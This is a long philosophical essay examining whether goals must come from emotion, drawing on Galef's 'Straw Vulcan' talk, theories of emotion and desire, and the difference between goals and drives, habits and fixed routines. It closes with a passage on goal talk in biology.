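# Must Goals Come from Emotion? Emotional Drives and Decision-Theoretic Reasons for Action

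## The claim that goals come from emotion

An agent is anything that acts to bring about outcomes, which includes people, some animals and perhaps machines. A goal is an outcome that an agent represents and chooses its actions to bring about. Many people hold that goals depend on emotion, so that someone who felt nothing would want nothing and would have no reason to act. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot motivate anyone, as the philosopher Mark Collier notes on AskPhilosophers (2009). Julia Galef, a writer and podcaster on rationality, plainly stated that goals depend on emotion in "The Straw Vulcan", a 2011 talk at Skepticon, a conference for sceptics. *Communicating rationality to the public* (2011), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes the full transcript, with a dispute about it in the comments.

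An emotion is an episode such as fear or joy, usually with a feeling, an evaluation of something and a readiness to act. Affect is felt pleasantness or unpleasantness, whether or not it belongs to an emotion. A desire is the state of wanting something, and a preference is an agent's ranking of one option or outcome above another. These usually occur together in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she has to wait, she will feel the urge to make one. The dispute is over whether an agent could act this way without the feeling.

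### Where the goal comes from

*Star Trek* presents Spock, its half-Vulcan science officer, as the logical one, and his people have trained themselves to suppress emotion. Galef took the name "Straw Vulcan" from the website TV Tropes for characters of this type, whose supposed rationality is a caricature that the writers set up to fail. She distinguishes epistemic rationality, the method of getting an accurate view of the world, from instrumental rationality, the method most likely to achieve your goals, whatever they are, but neither kind supplies the goals themselves.

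In what she calls the Spock model, a person starts with a goal and reasons out which action will achieve it, and emotion only interferes. She grants that anger can hide the obvious fact that lashing out will backfire, and that anxious people greatly overestimate risks. But she thinks the model is incomplete, because its diagram begins with a box marked "Goal" and nothing leads into the box. She told the audience that goals do not come down to us from on high. In her view, we have them only because we have emotions, because we care about some outcomes more than others and feel positively about some and negatively about others. She argues that someone who cared about no state of the world more than any other, an outlook she summed up as "Meh!", could reason superbly and still never have a reason to do anything. She says even the wish to be rational depends on caring more about having the truth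 than about being ignorant.

Her argument, in steps, runs like this:

1. An agent has a reason to do something only if it ranks some outcome above another.
2. An agent ranks one outcome above another only if it cares about the one more than the other.
3. To care about an outcome is to feel positively or negatively about it, which is to have an emotion.
4. So an agent without emotions has no reason to do anything, and no goals.

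The conclusion follows if "care" means the same thing throughout, but either reading of the word leaves one step in doubt. If caring more about an outcome is just preferring it, step 2 is close to a tautology, but step 3 needs an argument. Galef offers none; she puts caring and feeling side by side in one sentence, as if mentioning the feeling only explained what caring is. If caring means having warm or cold feelings, step 3 is trivial, but step 2 becomes doubtful, because it now denies that anyone can rank outcomes without such feelings. Her imagined indifferent person does not help decide between these readings, because that person has lost both the ranking and the feeling. A fair test would remove only the feeling and check whether any ranking survived.

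She also claims that people need emotion to weigh their options, citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with brain damage. This claim and the claim that goals come from emotion could each be true without the other.

### Final and instrumental goals

*Summary of "The Straw Vulcan"* (2011), which summarises the talk on the same forum, illustrates the claim with a choice of holiday: without emotional desires, you would have no motivation to choose a calm beach over a nuclear waste site. The example is too easy to counter. A traveller could rule out the waste site because radiation might shorten her life, without feeling anything. Galef's defender would then ask why she wants a long life, which is harder to explain without appealing to emotion.

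Her goal of avoiding the waste site is an instrumental goal, which she holds because it serves another goal. If she wants a long life for its own sake, that is a final goal. Philosophers make a similar distinction about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and extrinsic value as any other value. An instrumental goal needs no emotion of its own, because reasoning can derive it from a final goal and a belief about what would bring that goal about. Reasoning can derive a very long chain of instrumental goals in this way, each serving the next, with a final goal at the end. So the claim that goals come from emotion is a claim about final goals.

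Galef herself uses the distinction against another habit of Straw Vulcans, valuing only what they can count. When Spock learns that Captain Kirk is alive, he explains away his evident joy as logical relief that Starfleet has not lost a highly proficient captain. Galef replies that it makes no sense to value proficiency and productivity for their own sake, because, like money, they are useful only for what they can get you. She says that if Spock isn't allowed to be glad that his friend is alive, he has no reason to care about efficiency either.

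This is in tension with her remark elsewhere in the talk that you can't be wrong about what you want. Suppose a man wanted productivity for its own sake, and would still want it if it brought him and his friends nothing. He would be odd, but by her own remark he would not be mistaken, and her argument gives no reason to think his goal is impossible. Her argument would imply that he must feel something about productivity, but that repeats the step from caring about something to feeling something about it.

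### Nesov's objection

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum, disagreed with this part of the talk. He accepted that emotions significantly determine human goals, but denied that this is what makes something a goal, or that goals have to work through emotion even in humans. He wrote that you can do something despite not wanting to, and that a belief may then explain what you did. In his view, taking cues from your emotions is a heuristic (a shortcut that usually works), and he thought the talk gave the impression that it was part of the definition of a goal. He added in passing that the same way of thinking leads people to say that an AI without emotions would "just sit there, doing nothing".

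An everyday case shows what he had in mind. A woman has promised her neighbour that she will go to a residents' meeting about drainage and take notes. That evening she is tired, bored by the subject and less fond of the neighbour than she was. Nobody would blame her for staying at home, but she goes because she said she would.

Nesov argued that the drives which let beliefs move a person are always present, whatever the person believes. (He uses "drive" loosely, for any standing tendency to act on beliefs of a certain sort. More strictly, a drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that pushes towards a class of behaviour without needing a represented outcome.) A second woman with the same character who had made no promise would stay on the sofa. The two women differ only in what they believe they have promised, so the belief explains why they act differently. That seems right, but it isn't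 enough for his argument, because a standing tendency to keep promises is still something in the woman that moves her, and Galef's defender can say that this tendency is her caring. Another commenter asked whether anyone could trace a goal back to an entirely non-emotional desire, and suspected that the attempt would turn into a quarrel over the word "emotion". Part of it would, but whether the tendency to keep promises depends on affect is a question of fact.

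The user daenerys, who had transcribed the talk, gave Nesov a different answer. Galef was speaking about human rationality, daenerys said, and an introductory talk may leave out exceptions, as a first course in physics does. Daenerys added that a superintelligence might not need emotions to have goals, but that humans do. Nesov replied that the remark about AI was incidental and that a mistaken claim does not improve a good explanation. Limiting the claim to humans answers any objection about machines, but it does not answer Nesov's objection, which was also about humans.

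A reader listed eight things that Galef's slogan (emotions are necessary for forming goals, and rationality is "lame without them") might mean. The eight readings combined three choices: whether emotions are necessary logically or only for humans, whether "lame" means incapacitated or of no normative value, and whether "them" refers to emotions or to goals. Galef replied that she meant that emotions are necessary for humans to form goals, and that rationality has no normative value to humans without goals. She also uploaded her diagram of ideal decision-making with "human" and an asterisk in its title, and said she now realised she needed the modifier, "at least on Less Wrong".

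She wondered whether this was much the same as saying that rationality has no value to humans without emotions. A commenter pointed out that the two claims are equivalent only if emotions are sufficient for goals as well as necessary, and there is some reason to doubt that they are sufficient. In *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, Wiegman (2020) defines a goal as a unified representation that determines both how an agent selects its behaviour and what would count as success, and he argues that mental processes could influence behaviour without any such representation. A man who kicks a chair in a rage, for example, may not be trying to achieve anything. Another objection in the thread was that, even if people need emotion to form a goal, it would be strange to say that losing the emotion wipes out the goals they already have. The woman may well have felt warmly towards her neighbour on the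 day she promised, but by the evening of the meeting she still had the goal without the warmth.

### Four meanings of "must"

People who say that goals must come from emotion can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

People who say that goals come from emotion may mean it as a matter of definition, so that whatever got the woman out of the house counts as an emotion or a desire. "Desire" has an established use of this kind. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often use the word in a technical sense, to mean any mental state that motivates. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire by the role it plays, together with belief, in producing action, and leaves open whether any particular feeling goes with it. In this sense, the fact that the woman went is enough to establish that she wanted to go.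 But it doesn't follow that she felt anything, and if "emotion" is used just as broadly, Spock counts as emotional by definition.

As a claim about human psychology, the idea that goals must come from emotion could be false. It means that without affect, people would form no goals or would not act on them. Its defenders differ over how much of this they assert. Luke Muehlhauser's retelling of the talk, *Why Spock is Not Rational*, has emotions creating "many of our goals", which Nesov could accept. Lecture notes on the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *How the Mind Works*, the University of Houston's *Intro Mind Notes, Week 11*, make the stronger claim that without emotions we would take no action at all. In the passage that Skeptic Ink's *On Human Emotions* (2014) reproduces, Pinker writes that emotions "set the brain's highest-level goals". He gives the example of an animal that is both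 hungry and thirsty and must not waver between the berry bush and the lake. This is a good argument that something has to commit the animal to one goal at a time. But the animal already has both goals, so the example supports only the weaker claim that emotions select among goals, not that they create them.

The promise looks like a counterexample to the stronger psychological versions, because the woman would report no feeling in favour of going. An earlier LessWrong essay, *Spock's Dirty Little Secret* (2009) by the user pjeby, offers a possible reply. Pjeby holds that the brain tags every thought as good or bad with small bodily reactions, which Damasio calls somatic markers, and that people seldom notice them while reasoning. He predicts that a brain scanner and a polygraph would detect these reactions even in people who insist that they are being purely logical. So perhaps the woman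 did feel a twinge at the thought of staying in, but it was too faint to mention. To support the claim, an experimenter would have to find the twinge and also show that she would have stayed at home without it.

The claim is much harder to defend if it is meant to hold for any possible agent, because a single coherent counterexample would refute it. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks Spock is one. In *Emotions*, he describes Spock as having needs, desires, values and even an aesthetic sense, but no emotion, and finds nothing unintelligible in the description. A reader, Lorne Loxterkamp, objected that anyone with desires and values cares about things, and so must feel disappointment and regret when they go badly. McGinn answered that Spock's caring is a judgement that one outcome would be better and a readiness to help bring it about, and that neither requires a feeling. A being of that kind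 could keep the promise about the drainage meeting. By contrast, pjeby thinks a mind without emotion would really be like Kai, an undead assassin from another science-fiction series who has no goals or cares of his own and mostly does as others ask. Neither character can settle the matter, because scriptwriters decided whether each would have values. But McGinn's description does put the burden on his opponents to say where the contradiction is.

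The remaining meaning concerns justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes motivating reasons, the considerations that an agent takes to favour an action and that guide her in it, from normative reasons, which favour or justify the action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer. If a friend asks the woman why she is going out in the rain, she will say "I promised", and she will be giving both kinds of reason. If emotion is the source of justification, her promise counts in favour of going only because she, or somebody, has feelings about promises. Some philosophers tie reasons to emotion more carefully. In *Seeing What to Do*, Sabine Döring rejects the usual belief-desire models because, she argues, they separate the reasons that justify an action from the reasons that move the agent. She concludes that only an appeal to emotion can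 establish rational motivation. Helm, who also thinks emotions are fundamental to practical reasoning, starts from cases in which a person can list the considerations on each side, cannot say why one side outweighs the other, and sensibly chooses the option that "feels" right.

Galef wants people to check their desires for epistemic irrationality before they adopt them as goals. She calls an emotion epistemically irrational when it rests on a false picture of the world, as when a wife is angry that her husband never asked about her presentation, though she had never told him it mattered. Nesov thought this still made personal emotion the source of purpose, with some exceptions. The drainage meeting shows that guilt and a reason to act can occur separately. If the residents had called the meeting off and the woman still felt guilty on her sofa, her guilt would give her no reason to stand outside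 a locked hall. When the meeting did take place, feeling no guilt would hardly have released her from her promise.

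## What emotions and desires are

Step 3 of Galef's argument is that caring about an outcome means feeling positively or negatively about it, and so having an emotion. Whether that is true depends on what an emotion is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, theorists mostly agree on the typical characteristics of emotions but not on their nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates those characteristics with a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She takes the bear to be dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her jaw drops, she tends to flee, and her attention stays on the bear. Theorists disagree about which of these parts makes the episode fear, and so they also disagree about whether fear could give her a goal.

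### Theories of emotion

The psychologist William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. On his view, seeing a bear directly makes a hiker tremble, and her awareness of the trembling is her fear. The philosopher John Dewey objected that emotions would then not cause the actions we use them to explain. The psychologist Magda Arnold later asked why the body reacts in the first place. This question raises a problem for deriving goals from emotion in James's sense. A hiker who trembles at bears but not at birch trees is already responding to them differently before any emotion occurs. Her fear could still affect what she does next, but it can't explain why the bear mattered to her in the first place.

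Arnold's own answer was appraisal, the process by which a person works out, often without thinking, what a situation means for her. Richard Lazarus, another psychologist, gave appraisal six dimensions. Two are whether an event bears on a person's goals and whether it helps or hinders them. The other four are how the self is involved, who deserves blame or credit, how well the person can cope, and what she expects to happen. On this account, someone with no goals could not feel guilty, for example, because guilt comes from appraising an event as relevant to one's goals, contrary to them, a moral transgression, and one's own fault.

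Other appraisal theories also put goals or concerns first. *Am I Winning or Losing?* describes Nico Frijda's view that people pursuing a goal constantly monitor the gap between their current state and the state they desire. According to *Demystifying the Role of Goal-Related Processes in Explaining the Effects of Emotion*, by Stussi, Gaudré and Sander, one key determinant of emotion is whether an event makes a major concern more or less likely to be satisfied. Rainer Reisenzein's belief-desire theory goes further and explains emotions as the products of comparisons. Suppose a voter wants her candidate to win but believes the candidate will lose. When she learns that the candidate has won, one mechanism compares the news with her belief and produces surprise, while another compares it with her desire and produces pleasure. If she had no desire for the candidate to win, she would be surprised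 but not pleased.

The evidence for this order of events is weaker than the theories imply. Much of it comes from people's reports of their appraisals and emotions. Critics say these reports show what people think makes an emotion appropriate, which may not be what caused it. Someone who says she felt guilty because she broke a rule may only be explaining what guilt is. Even if the critics are right, emotions would still depend on concerns in another way, because nobody could make sense of guilt about something that did not matter to the person feeling it.

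Motivational theories give the emotion-first view its best chance of being right. In *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, Scarantino argues that philosophers who based their theories on appraisals and feelings have not explained how emotions move us to act. He identifies an emotion with whatever causes a state of readiness to act, whether or not the person feels that readiness. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, by contrast, think emotions are feelings of such readiness. The hiker's fear of the bear has given her a new goal, to get away from it. But this goal could be instrumental, since escaping would keep her alive, which she wanted before she met the bear.

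In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls describes a person whose company is rewarding. Seeing or thinking of her makes us happy, and the happiness may make us want to travel to meet her. If we want to see her for her own sake, and not as a means to being happy, then an emotion has produced a new final goal. Rolls's theory offers a plausible explanation of how some final goals could begin, though it does not say that all of them begin this way.

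Agnes Moors, a psychologist at KU Leuven in Belgium, reverses the order. Her goal-directed theory explains behaviour by a cycle, which *Behavioral Reluctance in Adopting Open Access Publishing* illustrates with a dinner. You have cooked for a friend, who says the food does not taste good. This conflicts with your existing goal of being seen as a good cook, so you form a second goal, to reduce the mismatch. You could change the dish until your friend likes it, give up on being a good cook, or decide that your friend has strange taste. You choose the option with the highest expected utility, which depends on how much you value each outcome and how likely you think it is. If that option requires action, you form a third goal, to carry out the action.

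Moors, in *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*, says that the goal at the start of the cycle is what philosophers call a desire. She means "desire" in a very thin sense, as a representation in words, images or some other format that is unconscious by default. She explains emotional and unemotional behaviour by the same cycle. Running, for example, activates the legs whether the runner is frightened or jogging. She therefore thinks science can do without emotions as a separate kind of cause.

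On Moors's theory, then, a goal comes before every emotional episode that the cycle produces. But her theory doesn't explain where the first goals come from. You might give up wanting to be a good cook because something else you value makes giving it up the better option, but then other goals explain the change. So the theory doesn't use emotion to explain final goals, and it doesn't offer another source for them.

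Moors's critics mostly raise a different objection. PhilPeople lists a 2026 reply by Moors to five commentaries, in which Scarantino and others raise problems including decisional paralysis and recalcitrant emotions. An emotion is recalcitrant when it persists against the person's own judgement, as when a visitor to the Grand Canyon is afraid on a transparent platform that she judges to be safe. It is hard to see what she would gain by being afraid. In *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion*, Pineda agrees with Moors that emotional episodes involve decisions, but argues that cases like this call for a second emotional mechanism. Moors already allows that a situation can trigger some responses directly, without the person weighing outcomes, though she treats these as the exception. If they are common, emotion would explain more behaviour than she thinks, but this would not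 help to show that goals come from emotion, because these responses don't involve a goal.

### The priority argument

The philosopher Robert Roberts gives the example of a father who is afraid that a fire will hurt his daughter. Roberts thinks that the father sees the fire as dangerous because he already desires that nothing bad should happen to her. The example suggests a general argument:

1. To fear something is to take it as a threat.
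2. A threat is always a threat to something one cares about.
3. So anyone who is afraid already cares about something.
4. So the fear cannot be what made her care about it.

The same argument applies to other emotions. People feel sad about losing something only if it mattered to them before they lost it. The father's concern may have come from an earlier emotion, such as his joy when his daughter was born. But if joy also depends on an event going well by the standard of something he already cared about, that joy required a still earlier concern. Unless the series goes back forever, some concern did not come from an emotion.

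Step 2 is the weakest. A suddenly looming object can frighten a baby who has no idea of her own safety. Moors suggests that evolution may have left us with innate links that make us flee from snakes without working out what fleeing is worth, possibly even when the snake is behind glass in a zoo. Fears like these may need only a body that can be harmed, which is not the same as caring about something. But a baby who flinches hasn't acquired a goal either, so these exceptions give Galef little support.

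The argument also shows only that an emotion does not create the concern it depends on. The emotion might still create other concerns. Suppose a man goes to a seaside town only for his sister's wedding, is delighted by the place, and spends the next ten years trying to move there. His delight may have depended on his already liking the sea, but he had no goal of living in that town until he felt that delight.

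### Concern as a disposition to feel

A defender of Galef can accept the argument but deny that it undermines her view. We ordinarily call some lasting dispositions emotions, such as hostility, as well as brief occurrences such as panic. The father's concern for his daughter might be a lasting disposition that makes him afraid when she is in danger, relieved when she is safe and miserable if she is hurt. The concern would then exist before the fear but still be affective. Helm's work lends support to this reply. He takes emotions to be pleasant or unpleasant feelings that something matters, and he says that something matters to you if, roughly, it is worthy of your attention and action.

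The reply is plausible for the father, since we would doubt that he loved his daughter if he felt nothing no matter what happened to her. But it changes Galef's claim. The father still cares about his daughter during dreamless sleep, when he feels nothing. The reply therefore treats caring as only a disposition to have feelings, which is a weaker claim than step 3.

A more serious difficulty is that a father's concern for his daughter also disposes him to act, such as by checking the smoke alarm and saving for her education. Defenders have to explain why the disposition to feel is the essential one. One father might do everything a devoted parent would do but feel no emotion, while another weeps over his daughter's troubles but never helps her. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly settle which of them cares more, and the main theories of desire would imply different answers.

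### Desire as a disposition to act

Since Hume, most philosophers have assumed that a desire is a state that motivates. Lauria and Deonna (2017) call this assumption the main dogma about desire in the introduction to their collection *The Nature of Desire*. On a simple version of the view, any disposition to bring something about is a desire, which would imply that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. The version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes as more sophisticated excludes such tics by referring to belief. On that version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. So Janet can want a mango without trying to get one, because she would buy one if it were more convenient.

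The belief clause still lets in some cases it should exclude. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. He has the disposition and the belief, but he doesn't want to double-fault. Some philosophers answer that a desire must have the function of producing the action, and that the nervous player's belief doesn't have this function. Warren Quinn's radio man is a harder case. Whenever he sees that a radio is off, he turns it on, but he isn't interested in music or news and sees no good in what he does. Quinn thought this disposition gave the man no reason to turn on radios, and others conclude that he doesn't even desire to.

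People also seem to have desires that no action could help satisfy, such as the desire never to have been born. Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who hope for sunshine but cannot behave in any way. An action theorist can call these states wishes rather than desires, or say that the creatures would act if they could. Strawson rules out the second reply by stipulating that the creatures have no dispositions to behave.

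If the action-based theory is right, step 3 is false. The flat father has the relevant dispositions, so he desires his daughter's good, and he would still desire it if he lost all capacity for emotion.

### Desire as pleasure

Strawson thinks desire is more closely linked to pleasure than to action. In the simple form of this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it seems not to be. This easily accounts for the Weather Watchers' desires, and it would support Galef, because a being that could feel neither pleasure nor displeasure would have no desires.

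In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies gives a counterexample to the claim that desiring something requires a disposition to be pleased on learning that it will happen. Charlotte wants to watch the sport bossaball again, but the idea appeals to her only because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. If she came to believe either that she would or that she wouldn't, she would lose all interest. So she wants to watch it, but she isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she will.

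Smithies concludes that the theory should refer to imagining instead of believing. On his version, to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure at it when you imagine it, or displeasure at its absence when you imagine that. Charlotte enjoys the thought of watching the game, so she counts as wanting to watch it. He also uses the theory to explain the mixed feelings of unrequited love. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena takes pleasure in imagining that Demetrius loves her and is pained that he doesn't.

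He gives three arguments for this theory. The first is that it explains how we know what we want. To find out whether you would like another glass of wine, you imagine having one and notice how you feel, but to find out whether someone else would like one, you have to ask or watch them. The second is that it explains why the radio man's disposition gives him no reason to act, since he takes no pleasure in the thought of turning radios on. The third is that it avoids the counterexamples to the action-based theory. Smithies adds a case from David Lewis, of a man who feels pain just as we do but in whom pain does not play its usual psychological role. In Smithies's version, the pain of a flame moves the man to keep his hand in it. Smithies says that the man wants the pain to stop, although nothing in his behaviour shows it.

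The theory has trouble with people who feel nothing at the time. Smithies describes Barbara, who is depressed and wants to keep watching a game in the hope of starting to enjoy it, but is too numb to be pleased when the barman leaves it on. He says that her depression masks her disposition to feel pleasure without removing it. He concedes that the difference is hard to explain, though he thinks this is a problem for dispositions in general. This difficulty makes his theory hard to test, because if a patient who felt nothing still seemed to want things, a defender could say that the disposition to feel pleasure was masked.

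Another objection, more important for the claim about goals, comes from the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a Kantian agent who wants to do his duty for its own sake but gets no pleasure from doing it. Smithies replies that if this man also takes no pleasure in the thought of doing his duty, and no displeasure in the thought of violating it, we can reasonably deny that he desires to do it. On Smithies's view, the man does his duty because he believes it is right. Smithies accepts that this means giving up the Humean theory of motivation, on which belief never moves an agent without a desire.

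This reply keeps desire tied to pleasure by allowing that people can act without desire. The Kantian agent represents an outcome, that his duty is done, and chooses his actions to bring it about, so he has a goal in the relevant sense. If Smithies is right, he has this goal without having a desire. The flat father could likewise have his daughter's safety as a goal without desiring it. So anyone who infers that goals require feeling because desires do must also show that every goal rests on a desire, which Smithies denies.

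### Desire as learning

A third theory starts from the brain. Timothy Schroeder argues that the dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and patterns of attention that we associate with desire. Carolyn Morillo had reached a similar view, but she identified the activity of this system with pleasure. Schroeder thinks this activity causes pleasure but is itself an unconscious form of learning, in which rewards change how the organism later responds. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning. If Nora desires tea, her representations of tea act as rewards, and she becomes more likely to repeat whatever she did to get the tea.

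This theory implies that a creature could have desires even if, by its nature, it could neither move nor feel, as long as it represented things and learned from them in the right way. Many people would say that such a creature wants nothing. Schroeder can reply that he is describing what desires turn out to be, much as chemists discovered what water is, and that ordinary opinion is a poor guide to this. But his reply works only if the reward system really is the single common cause, which is open to dispute. On his view, desire usually causes feeling, but feeling is not part of desire, so the learning-based theory supports step 3 no more than the action-based theory does.

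### Carruthers on pleasure and desire

The philosopher Peter Carruthers links desire closely to pleasure, but holds that pleasure need not be felt. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he rejects the common view that a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or to continue. You take pleasure in finishing an onerous task, for example, but you rarely want to prolong the finishing or start another such task. He thinks desire should be explained in terms of pleasure instead. On his account, when you consider a course of action, you picture its outcome, and evaluative networks in the brain respond to the picture with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of the representation, and a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it.

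Carruthers's theory resembles Smithies's, but Carruthers thinks pleasure can be unconscious. His example is the reward signals that the gut sends to structures deep in the brain when it detects sugar and fat. He also distinguishes affective desires from goal states, and thinks that many philosophers have conflated the two. He thinks pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions, but he doesn't define a goal as a desire. Someone could therefore agree with him about desire without accepting that all goals come from felt emotion.

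### How broad is "emotion"?

The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* explains that the word "emotion" originally meant agitated motion, and that it covers quiet states, such as being pleased about something, only because the metaphor is vague. This creates a dilemma for the claim that goals must come from emotion. If "emotion" covers any preference, the claim is trivially true, since even Spock then counts as emotional. The claim is informative if "emotion" means a felt episode, but it then faces counterexamples, including the sleeping father, the Kantian agent and the woman who keeps her promise to attend the drainage meeting.

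A similar problem arose for philosophers who identified emotions with judgements. Critics pointed out that people can judge that they have been wronged without being moved to do anything about it. Robert Solomon replied that the relevant judgements include a desire, and Martha Nussbaum that they are dynamic enough to contain the turmoil of emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if "judgement" is defined this broadly, the theory becomes trivially true at best. The same objection applies to anyone who responds to every example of an unemotional goal by claiming that it involves a very calm emotion.

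The best solution is something narrower than preference and broader than a felt episode, and valence is the strongest candidate. Valence is the positive or negative side of an affective state, what makes pain bad and joy good. In *On Valence* (2023), Carruthers says that all affective states have it, including emotions, moods, hunger and felt desires. It comes in degrees, so people can weigh the badness of a long walk against the goodness of what is at the end. He gives it a role in choosing between imagined alternatives, in learning what is good or bad from outcomes that are better or worse than expected, and in directing attention. An unconscious state can have valence, and he thinks almost all living creatures have it, including snails.

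The revised claim is that an agent can have goals only if some outcomes have positive or negative valence for it. This claim is substantive because valence has particular roles in learning and attention that a bare ranking need not have. An agent that ranked outcomes from a fixed list and never learned from results would have preferences without valence. The sleeping father and the calm promise-keeper feel nothing, but that alone doesn't refute the claim, because valence may be unconscious or may have had its effect earlier. The claim is therefore neither trivial nor refuted by these cases, as long as its defenders define valence independently of choice. If they counted anything that settles a choice as valence, the claim would become trivial again.

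What valence is also matters. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward argue that it is a kind of command, such as "more of this!" or "less of this!", directed at one's own experience. Carruthers warns that if valence underlies all decisions, this theory implies that we always act to secure experiences for ourselves. The father would be rescuing his daughter to get rid of his own fear. Carruthers thinks that valence represents how good or bad things are for the organism, so it can attach to the daughter's safety itself. But then valence depends on an appraisal, and the priority argument returns in a new form, because something must already make her safety count as good before the father's brain can represent it as good. That could be a prior goal, a built-in tendency or earlier learning, so the argument no longer shows that a goal must come first.

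It is not settled whether the revised claim is true. Carruthers reports growing agreement that valence is the common scale for intuitive decisions, but it is more controversial whether valence also underlies decisions that people reason out in words. Even when people compare imagined alternatives, he says, they generally choose the one with the best overall valence only if it does not conflict with goals they already have. A defender can say that valence produced those goals, but that would have to be shown separately, because the role of valence in choosing between present options does not show how someone acquired a goal years ago. And Galef's claim was about feeling, whereas a snail's valence or a signal from the gut may involve no feeling.

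## How goals differ from drives, habits and heuristics

Evidence that emotion moves people to act does not show that it gives them goals, because much behaviour has no goal behind it. For example, people may reach out of habit for a light switch that has been moved. Drives, habits and heuristics can all produce behaviour that looks purposeful, so observing an agent under ordinary conditions is not enough to distinguish them from goals.

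### What makes behaviour goal-directed

Behaviour is goal-directed if the agent represents an outcome and selects its actions because it has information that they will bring it about. The behaviour should change when the outcome loses its value or the action stops leading to it. A commuter who takes the train to get to her office will stay at home if the office is shut, and look for a bus if the trains aren't running. If she walks to the station on a day when she knows the office is shut, something other than the goal of getting to the office is causing her to do so.

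Wiegman adds that someone pursuing a goal should normally stop once he knows he has achieved it. A man who wants a cold beer and knows there is one in the fridge walks to the fridge, and normally stops once he knows he has the beer. If he knew the fridge was empty, the same goal would explain his doing something quite different.

None of these conditions mentions feeling, so Galef's claim needs evidence and a definition of "goal" won't establish it. She could still be right, since it might turn out that only beings with feelings can meet the conditions.

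### Drives and fixed routines

The American psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory of learning was at its most influential in the 1940s, tried to explain behaviour without represented outcomes. In his theory, a bodily need such as lack of food produces drive, which energises whatever the animal has learned to do. The tendency to make a response is the product of two quantities:

tendency to respond = drive × habit strength

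Habit strength is how strongly past rewards have linked a situation to a response. Suppose a rat at a junction has a habit strength of 0.6 for turning left and 0.3 for turning right. If its drive is 1, its tendencies to turn left and right are 0.6 and 0.3, and if its drive doubles, they become 1.2 and 0.6. Greater hunger makes the rat run harder, but its tendency to turn left is still twice its tendency to turn right, so drive alone doesn't determine which way it turns. Hull allowed, though, that hunger and thirst produce different bodily sensations, which can become linked to different responses. The rat turns left because turning left has been rewarded in the past, and the theory explains this without assuming that the rat thinks about the food at the end.

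A drive can have affect without a goal. Hunger is usually unpleasant, and a hungry person normally has a goal too, because she thinks of lunch. But a newborn baby can be hungry and cry from distress without any idea of milk, and so without a goal.

A fixed routine can look like planning, as in a well-known story about the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported doing this to one wasp forty times, with the same result each time. He also found wasps elsewhere that stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in, though retellings often omit this.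 *Sphex* may therefore be less rigid than the story suggests. But the wasp that checked forty times was not adjusting her means to an end, because she kept checking a burrow where she had just found nothing wrong.

Thermostats respond to results. Wiegman contrasts them with a simple clothes dryer, which runs for a set time whether or not the clothes are dry. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting and switches the heating on or off accordingly. It even fits one common description of desire, as a state that persists while the world doesn't match it and disposes its owner to change the world. Wiegman still denies that it has a goal, because it has no information that the heater warms rooms. Its designer built that assumption into the wiring. If an electrician connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, the thermostat would keep the air conditioner running as the room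 got colder.

In "The Blue-Minimizing Robot" (2011), an essay on LessWrong, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a robot that rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at any part of the image that is blue enough. An observer would say its goal was to rid the world of blue. But if someone fitted the camera with a lens that made blue things look red, the robot would roll past them and do nothing about the lens. Alexander argues that the robot carries out its program and isn't trying to minimise anything.

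The robot lacks a representation of a world with less blue in it and any knowledge of how to bring that world about. Disgust would supply neither if it were just a jolt that occurred whenever the camera registered blue and set off the laser. The robot would then act from something like emotion, but it would still roll past blue objects when it wore the lens.

### Is talk of goals in biology literally true?

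Biologists say that salmon aim to reach the stream where they hatched and that meerkats want to warn their companions. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks whether such statements are literally true, reflect a human bias that science should drop, or are a useful way of thinking. He gives different answers for three contexts.

One is a mid-twentieth-century debate about processes that reliably reach an endpoint despite disturbances, such as the growth of an embryo, the control of body temperature and migration. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by what these processes do. They can reach the endpoint by different routes, and they compensate when something pushes them off course, as the body does in keeping the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. Okasha thinks such definitions have failed. They don't easily exclude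 a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever you drop it. They also don't easily cover a salmon whose home stream has dried up, because its goal is then a place that no longer exists. He suspects that people group these processes together only because they all look like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. If they have something in common, he thinks the best candidate is an inner representation of the endpoint, conscious or not, that helps to produce the process.

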